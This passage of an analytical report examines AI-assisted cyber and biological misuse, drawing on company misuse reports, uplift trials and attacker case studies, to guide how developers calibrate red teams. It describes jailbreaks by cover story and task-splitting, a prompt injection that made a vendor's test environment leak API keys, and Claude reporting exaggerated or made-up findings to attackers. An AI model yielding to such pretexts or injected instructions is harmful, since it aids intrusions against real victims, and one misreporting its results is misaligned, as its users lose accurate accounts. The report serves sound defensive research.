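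The researchers also compared their baseline with the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they think carry out such attacks, the baseline implies about $600 million a year. This check is rough because it assumes that all the attackers earn about the same.

Nobody has yet checked the estimates of what AI adds in the same way. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect benchmark scores to changes in real attacks. Until such data exist, the reply is much stronger for the baseline estimates than for the estimates of AI's effect. Developers can use the method to find which assumptions matter most, then have a red team measure those. They shouldn't release a model just because the final dollar figure is below a limit, when the plausible range runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion.

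## What misuse reports show about attackers and what they miss

Murray and colleagues had no data on how AI changes real attacks. The closest substitutes are the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about people who have misused AI. Developers who want to imitate observed attackers have few other records to work from.

### How each company finds its cases

Anthropic uses automated systems to flag suspicious use of Claude. Its investigators follow up, ban the accounts and publish reports on some of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Since 2024, OpenAI has published similar reports on accounts it has banned.

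Google has more sources of evidence because it can study how people use Gemini and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from both with the group's own research. The group also monitors advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums, so it can find attackers who have never used Gemini.

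AI companies can also see preparations that victims can't. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, points out that in one 2025 campaign the attackers researched flaws and developed exploits (code that uses a flaw) through Anthropic's service, where the targets' security teams couldn't see them. Mandiant's investigators usually arrive after a break-in and have to reconstruct the attack from what the attacker left behind.

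### A year of Google's findings

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware the group had found that queries an AI model while it runs. The report listed five malicious programs with new AI features, three that Google had seen in real operations and two that it rated experimental. One of the experimental programs was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, but its author had switched that function off, and the program could not yet break into anything. Russian state hackers had used one of the three programs seen in real operations in Ukraine. That program got its commands from an open-weight Chinese model on the Hugging Face platform, so Google could not have found the attack in Gemini's records.

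Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Attackers could already do most of these tasks.

In its May report, Google said it had found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed had been made with the help of AI. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, let someone with a valid login skip the second security check. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's developers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

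The evidence that AI was involved came mainly from the style of the script, which had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score, all typical of AI-written programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model, though probably not Gemini, to help find the flaw as well as exploit it. The style is good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, which AI models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that AI helped find the flaw but doesn't prove it. If the criminals had deleted the comments and the fake score, Google might never have connected the exploit with AI.

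CyberInsider reports that by September Google had found a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* notes that Google had not yet seen an attack that AI ran from start to finish.

Ten weeks later, Google reported a fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of AI agents that compares widely used software before and after a security update. The system works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The system used both leading AI models and models the hackers ran themselves. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

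This does not mean attackers learned to automate an entire attack in those ten weeks. The investigation began because the hackers had left a server exposed online, according to Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French site 01net. If they had secured the server, Google might have found the system much later or not at all, and other groups may have built one earlier. The system was also "fully automated" only in a limited sense, because people built it and gave it access to AI models. Its method depends on flaws that software makers have already fixed, so websites that installed updates quickly enough had some protection.

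Google's counts need similar care. Otto reports that after updates fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them all as attacks would greatly overestimate what attackers could do. Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The total does not show how many of those attackers used AI.

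### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most misuse reports describe individual cases, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail to match the users' actions to ATT&CK techniques. This selection probably favoured people who had used Claude heavily before Anthropic caught them.

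The researchers summarised each account's activity and identified the techniques used. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and how much damage the attacker did or could have done.

Security specialists often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of these is zero, the total is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic wanted to know which users deserved attention, so it added the parts of its score instead. Suppose an inexperienced person with no bad intentions gets Claude to write a self-spreading attack program. We might score the person's profile at 0, Claude's contribution at 30 and the potential damage at 30, using invented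 numbers. Adding these gives 60, while multiplying them gives 0. If Anthropic relied on the multiplied score, it would ignore a case in which its safeguards had clearly failed.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An attacker who scores 60 won't necessarily succeed twice as often, or do twice as much damage, as one who scores 30. The scores therefore can't serve as the probability of success in Murray and colleagues' formula for yearly damage.

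The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues believe attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

In the first half of the study, there was about one higher-risk user for every two low-risk ones. In the second half, there were about 1.3 for every low-risk user. For better detection alone to explain this increase, Anthropic would have had to become roughly 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk users, compared with low-risk ones. That is a big improvement for six months, but it is not impossible. Anthropic expanded its detection of hacking after it discovered a major espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, about when the second half began.

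Other results suggest that some of the change was real. Use of Claude rose by 8.9 per cent for finding accounts on a victim's system and by 6.2 per cent for automating the removal of stolen data, but fell by 12 per cent for developing attack tools. These changes are much smaller than the rise in risk scores, and the typical user relied on Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Since Claude's contribution is part of the score, an attacker could also score higher just by switching to a better model, which would make them more dangerous but not more skilled.

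Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent can't show this, because a share of a selected group can rise while the total number of attackers falls.

Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move around a network they had already entered.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
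|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another | 6.5% (54 accounts) |
| Using remote services to reach other machines | Under 1.5% (fewer than 12 accounts) |

The third row does not necessarily mean that more than half of the users had broken into something, since an attacker can ask for a program that will collect files later.

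The 54 users who moved between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues consider this movement the best single sign of a high-risk user. The link may be partly circular, because the score already reflects what the attacker used Claude to do.

The 6.5 per cent figure may also be low partly because of the bans. If Anthropic bans someone who is still writing malware, its records won't show what that person would have done inside a network. Attackers may also switch to another model, or work by hand, once they get in. The low figure is therefore not a good reason to leave these later stages out of a red-team exercise.

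Guru and colleagues also compared each attacker's apparent technical skill with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill could account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing skill from the calculation did not change the order of the six highest-risk users. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

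These correlations describe only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic might notice someone who appears skilled or who asks for something obviously dangerous. If people who do neither tend to escape notice, skill and risk will look less closely related among banned users than among all attackers. Skilled attackers who hide well will also be missing from the data. The study compares skill with a measure of how concerning the misuse was, so it can't show whether skilled attackers succeed more often.

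### Testing a report against a disputed case

The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a misuse report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

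The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

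Anthropic disclosed some details that make the attack look less impressive. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results. These admissions make the report more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model's abilities could have left them out.

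Outside experts still had doubts. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report had no "indicators of compromise". These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders can't tell whether the same group attacked them too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in.

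Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also said that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers the work of carrying out the attacks but apparently not the work of building that software. A red team given the finished software would therefore skip the step that took the most human skill.

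Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. RAND's OC3, the level for criminal syndicates, has about the same number of experienced professionals, yet Anthropic believes a state was responsible. Only the staff numbers can be compared, because Klein gave no budget or preparation time. Still, the match shows why a red team shouldn't treat one observed operation as the limit of what the group or state behind it can do.

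Anthropic's reasons for suspecting China included overlaps with the equipment and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and working hours of 9am to 6pm with weekends off. Klein said there was other evidence that the company could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. There is no direct evidence for this motive, but if any state keeps its best methods away from American AI companies, those companies' reports will show only the operations it was willing to expose.

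Later publications have supported some of Anthropic's account but not all of it. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the campaign, but its entry appears to rely on Anthropic's own report for the details, so it is not independent confirmation. Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and some low-risk users had used more. GTG-1002 differed from them because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. ATT&CK has no code for this, so a red team that copied the 30 techniques without the software would be much weaker than GTG-1002.

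In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, was now working in a similar way. Part of the reason is that anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build. According to Otto, Google found attackers using PentAGI and similar software against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. Anthropic has also become more open, and its September report includes indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage case and cites a Microsoft report on one of the same methods.

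Anthropic's account of how someone used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations is credible, because the company had the records and other attackers have since used similar methods. The link to China is harder to judge from public information. The weakest part of the account is the estimate of how much difference Claude made, since outsiders can't compare the campaign with what the same people would have achieved using ordinary tools.

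### Attackers who never appear

Misuse reports can include only attackers who were caught, and many of those were careless. An Iranian group pasted the address of its control server and the key to its encrypted messages into Gemini while asking for help with a script, which revealed both to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report exposed the address of the server that ran the operation. An attacker who avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in either company's reports.

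Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable ones it has found. Writing mainly about notable cases makes attackers look stronger than they are. Catching mainly careless people has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Companies that monitor accounts can't see attackers who run an open-weight or private model on their own computers. Google can still find these attackers through their victims or through mistakes such as an exposed server, as the November 2026 case shows, but only after they have attacked someone or left evidence behind. Someone who uses a private model to plan a biological attack may leave nothing for Mandiant to find.

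Even a simple count of cases is hard to interpret, because the share of attackers who get caught can change. Suppose a company catches 50 attackers one year and 5 the next. If it caught half of all attackers in the first year and 5 per cent in the second, there were about 100 attackers in both years. The 90 per cent fall in cases would mean that attackers had become better at hiding, which is a reason to make the red team stronger. The second estimate is also much less precise. If each attacker has the same independent chance of getting caught, 50 cases at a 50 per cent detection rate suggest a total of roughly 80 to 120, while 5 cases at a 5 per cent rate could easily mean anywhere from 30 to 230.

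Misuse reports can also distort the mix of attackers, because some kinds of attacker are caught more often than others. Suppose a company faces 80 careless novices and 20 careful experts, and catches half of the novices but only 5 per cent of the experts. It would expect to find 40 novices and one expert. Experts would make up a fifth of the attackers but only about 2 per cent of the known cases, so a red team based on the typical case would be far too weak to represent them.

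These examples assume that the company knows its detection rate, which it usually doesn't. A red team could help measure it. The company could ask testers of different skill levels to misuse the model from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who look for misuse, and count how many testers the staff catch. If they caught 8 of 20, the detection rate for people like those testers would be about 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error. The result would not apply to attackers who hide better than the testers do, and it would not include anyone who uses another company's model. But it would give developers some basis for estimating the number of attackers from the number of cases.

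### What this means for a red team

People who favour imitating observed attackers can learn a lot from these reports if they treat them mainly as evidence of what is possible. One well-documented attack is enough to show that attackers can do something, however biased the sample. Google's November 2026 case means that a red team testing a public website should be able to exploit newly fixed flaws automatically, but it does not show how many attackers can do the same.

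The reports also help red teams choose methods. In several of them, attackers got around a model's safeguards with a simple cover story. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Gemini refused to help one user, then gave useful answers after the user claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. GTG-1002 pretended to work for security companies, and other attackers have told models to act as security auditors. A safeguard test should include such stories even if the red team also has much more sophisticated attacks, because they take almost no effort and real attackers use them.

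The reports are much less useful for setting an upper limit on attackers' strength. A developer that read in September 2026 that Google had seen no fully automated attack might have decided to test only against attacks directed by a person, and that decision would have looked wrong by mid-November. The absence of a reported case proves little, especially when attackers have a reason to hide and can use models that nobody monitors.

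But developers can't ignore the reports either, because their assumptions about the strongest attacker can also be too modest. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that by September, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was willing to assume that all attackers used AI in some way. That may be too broad, but a theft test in which the red team has no AI would now need a special justification. A developer could start with the strongest methods in the reports, then add skill, time or better models to allow for attackers nobody has caught. How much to add is still a judgement, but it should be more for attackers with both a strong reason to hide and the means to do it.

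## Whether lack of skill still holds attackers back

Descriptions of attackers, such as RAND's amateurs and Magic's undergraduate, usually include their level of training, so a developer can recruit testers with the same training. But if an AI model can supply the skill an attacker lacks, those testers may be much weaker than the attacker, because they get less out of the model or don't have access to it.

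Anthropic argues in a heading of its September 2026 report on hacking that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Three of the report's cases bear directly on that claim.

### Students, an activist and experienced thieves

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 spoke Chinese and probably worked from Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing, but they were not beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group set up AI agents that searched around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment and security software. The agents took the software apart, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code on copies in the group's lab. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

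GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and it got into a retailer's live systems. Anthropic also saw the group try to exploit equipment belonging to several governments, but doesn't link the newly found flaws to any of the three break-ins. The group got some of its access through weak or stolen passwords. The case is good evidence that a small team with some training can automate the search for flaws, but weaker evidence that the search helped the team break in.

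GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist directed AI agents that studied targets, reviewed code and checked each other's findings. With Claude's help, the activist also wrote an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it on at least four sites. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data that included the names of party donors and members, then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but it doesn't describe what this person could do beforehand, so it is impossible to tell how much of the skill came from Claude.

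The members of GTG-50014 had more of a track record. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same member then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals often just told Claude what they wanted and let it figure out the victim's systems, which they might not have understood. They knew how to choose victims and make money from stolen data, and Claude did much of the technical work in between.

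### Judging attackers by their methods

Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or another well-funded group, because few others could afford the team of specialists needed to write custom tools and attack dozens of victims at once. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because it has seen a spy service, criminals and a lone activist all use AI to do the work of such a team.

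A hypothetical example shows how AI could make an attack's sophistication weaker evidence that a state was behind it. Suppose there are 100 state operations and 100 criminal ones, and that 90 of the state operations look sophisticated but only 10 of the criminal ones do. An investigator who finds a sophisticated attack can be 90 per cent sure that a state was behind it. If AI raises the number of sophisticated-looking criminal operations from 10 to 80, that figure drops to 53 per cent.

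Other clues still help identify and link attackers. Anthropic could place GTG-10007 in a particular city, and it connected the ShinyHunters affiliates through their similar methods and aims. But a red team can no longer assume that the people behind a sophisticated attack had years of training. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts supports this conclusion, as it found only a weak link between skill and risk.

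Anthropic goes further and says that states and smaller groups now differ mainly in what they want. That is too strong, because an AI model doesn't supply the legal cover and intercepted communications that RAND assumes attackers at its top two levels have.

### What the trials found

Uplift trials provide the comparison group that misuse cases lack. Three such trials tested different kinds of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), conducted on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute, tested hacking.

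| | Biology on a computer | Biology in a laboratory | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
| Participants | 57 biology novices | 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of such work | 157 people, from novices to technical users |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to eight hours |
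| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Mostly no significant difference |
| Strongest sign that AI helped | Novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests | 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI, 55.3% without | 18 percentage points more novices finished the easiest attack |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. That is an odds ratio, but accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is unfair to them if the novices spent longer.

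The 57 participants were also more varied than the word "novice" suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long computer tasks. Although the participants were beginners in biology, some already had experience testing or prompting AI models.

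On many tests, the models did better alone than with a novice. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues think the novices may have trusted the models too little. If so, a less knowledgeable attacker who interfered less could do better. AI gave novices an advantage on seven of the eight tests. For the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's help on the other tests came from finding the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the eighth test.

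The laboratory trial gave a very different result. Hong and colleagues asked people to complete five tasks similar to the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included wrong ones. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

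AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the others to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

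One of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. In a survey before the results, the experts and forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had five people in each group. The AI group did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

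The UK government sounds more alarmed. When it announced the AI Security Institute's first report on AI trends, it said AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The two findings are compatible if the government meant single tasks, such as growing cells, rather than a whole project.

In the hacking trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and a reason to keep going. But almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The AI's refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-up requests.

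That result became outdated within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the earlier trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, whereas Claude Code did the work itself. Because Sperisen and colleagues changed both the model and the way of using it, they can't say which mattered more.

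The retest is an imperfect measure of what novices can do. Most importantly, nobody was defending the systems. Researchers ran the retest rather than beginners, although they expect that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. One model also built on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Biologists rely on *tacit knowledge*, or know-how they can't fully explain. For example, an experienced technician can see that cells look unhealthy, or handle them without contaminating them. People usually learn these skills by watching and practising, so a beginner may still not know what to do with a real dish of cells, even with help from a model trained on every textbook.

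The laboratory trial provides some support for this explanation, but a lack of ordinary book knowledge held participants back as well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what text can't. Yet growing cells supposedly depended most on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. The participants with AI had more trouble joining pieces of DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues point out that experts might have noticed such mistakes, while novices often didn't know enough to question the answer.

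Good instructions don't always produce a good plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased Amazon model, some had only the internet, and some improved their first plan with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They rated 19 to 69 per cent of the AI-assisted plans as having expert-level instruction, depending on the type of weapon. Yet the model gave "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and that uplift was no longer found in a retest after Amazon changed the model.

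Amazon, which was testing its own model, counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model didn't meet this demanding standard for the other three types of weapon, but smaller improvements may have gone uncounted.

Unlike laboratory work, hacking consists entirely of steps an AI agent can do itself, by typing commands. It sees errors within seconds and can try again at almost no cost. A biologist may wait days to find out that a culture has died, and then needs new materials. Hackers also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which actions will alert a defender, but a practice system without defenders doesn't test it. The difference between hacking and laboratory work explains why AI could improve novices' answers, make little measurable difference in the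 laboratory and then, a few months later, complete whole intrusions by itself.

### Reasons to doubt that skill has stopped mattering

Sceptics can point out that most of the attackers in these cases already had skills. The ShinyHunters affiliates were practised criminals, and one claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that person had also attacked. The students in GTG-10007 were training for the profession. Only the activist might have been a beginner, and nobody outside the investigation can check this.

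Criminals' conversations also suggest that beginners gain little from AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They found that skilled people used AI to check code and look things up, while unskilled people preferred ready-made attack scripts. Beginners also valued the company and status that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot doesn't provide. AI was having its largest effects on fake accounts, fraudulent messages and similar schemes that criminals had already largely automated.

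Results from a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the same. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents, and that experienced teams gained from them while less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box says beginners may not know enough to direct an agent or check its work. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more than technical users, with an increase of 18 percentage points compared with 5. Neither result settles who gains more. The contest teams chose whether to use AI, so the less skilled teams that used it may already have been weaker than those that didn't. RAND assigned people at random, but the difference it found could be due to chance.

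The attackers' targets were also often easy. Anthropic says the attacks in its report relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated equipment, and that people still chose the targets. Because Anthropic published the most notable cases, the report leaves out beginners who asked Claude for help and failed.

The best reply is that people who depend on ready-made scripts can attack only the flaws for which a skilled person has already written one, and Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code could write and run such scripts on demand. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before that retest, and the people they studied had mostly used earlier tools. Forums may also be slow to reflect the change, since someone whose agent works has less need to ask strangers for help.

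Attackers with limited skill can still break into poorly secured systems, and there are many of these. The Record reports that Amazon found a Russian-speaking attacker of low to medium skill who used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about a month. The attacker exploited weak settings rather than advanced flaws. Lack of skill might still stop attackers from breaching an AI developer with well-maintained systems and staff who respond to alarms, because none of these trials or cases shows an unskilled person getting past such defences.

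The missing failures matter less than they seem to, because even a low success rate can produce victims. If one unskilled attacker in 200 succeeds with AI and 1,000 people try, about five will succeed, and the 995 failures won't make those five attackers' victims any safer. The failures do matter for estimating total harm, as Murray and colleagues tried to do.

### Choosing the testers

If the sceptics are right, a developer should choose testers with the same training as the attacker and give them the same AI tools, because experts would make the attacker look too strong. If Anthropic is right, the developer should worry less about the attacker's qualifications and choose people who can get the most out of an AI agent. The evidence favours different choices for different tests.

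To test whether someone can break into a company, the developer could start by giving a current agent a few plain instructions and letting it run. The RAND retest cost less than $20, and RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000, so even the weakest reference attacker could afford many such runs. A few human novices would be a poor substitute, because if each had a one in 200 chance of success, five working separately would all fail about 97.5 per cent of the time. The developer should then add an experienced tester, who can notice when the agent is stuck or wrong and knows how to avoid live defenders. If the agent succeeds only with that person's help, lack of skill still holds attackers back.

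Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons need participants with some scientific training. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the biology group to have passed at least one relevant college-level course, but excluded anyone with a degree in the field. They reasoned that someone with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, while an expert wouldn't need it. The laboratory results fit their reasoning about novices, but their reasoning about experts is doubtful, because an expert can be capable of one attack and still need help with a worse one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR's author wants trials of whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapons, though these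 would be much harder to run. A developer that tests only beginners could therefore miss the people its model helps most.

Red teams should grade an attacker's skill with AI separately from their skill in biology, as Zhang's profiles already do. The participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of AI training, and 40 per cent of those given AI never showed it a picture of their work. A real attacker could practise for months. Testers who represent a biology novice should therefore be new to biology but experienced with AI, unless there is evidence that the attacker is new to both.

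No group of volunteers will match real attackers exactly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges that a truly representative sample is probably impossible, and recommends recording participants' individual characteristics so that researchers can learn how different people use AI. A developer could do the same, giving the same agent to beginners, people with some training and experts. If all three groups reach the goal about equally often, the developer can stop using people's level of training to set the red team's strength. If only the experts reach it, the developer should find out which step stopped the others and repeat that part of the test whenever a better model appears.

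## Which models and how much computing power attackers can get

What an AI agent can do for an attacker depends on which model runs it and how long the attacker can keep it running. The companies that run the best closed models add safeguards and watch for misuse. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can alter it to remove the safeguards and run it unmonitored, but open-weight models are less capable. Some attackers avoid this tradeoff by using other people's accounts or copying a closed model.

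### Accounts, resellers and stolen keys

Many attackers need only an ordinary account and a cover story. Those who can't open an account often go through a reseller. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to operate there. Resellers evade these restrictions by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then passing their customers' requests through those accounts.

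Buyers of resold model access can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic logins, and sold those logins to other resellers.

Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist behind GTG-50029 wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, and ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen ones. Switching between keys also hid the activist's requests among those of the real owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

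An attacker with a stolen key can use more computing power than their own budget would buy. RAND allows an amateur $1,000, but an amateur with a large company's key can spend the company's money until someone notices the bill. A red team imitating such an attacker should therefore get a computing budget based on how much an attacker could plausibly spend with a stolen key.

A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's keys to several companies' models. The group had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, and had tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. It got the keys by planting instructions in the vendor's automated test environment that caused the environment to reveal them. The group switched to those keys for its own attacks and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

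The group's stated goal was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released yet. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Anthropic says the group never got into the company's own systems. One group's failure doesn't prove that unreleased models are safe from criminals, but its attempts show where some criminals look. Vendors and outside evaluators may hold keys or early access, and a theft test that covers only the developer's own network would miss them.

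### Copying a model or stealing its weights

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through fake accounts and resellers. It gives figures for five of them:

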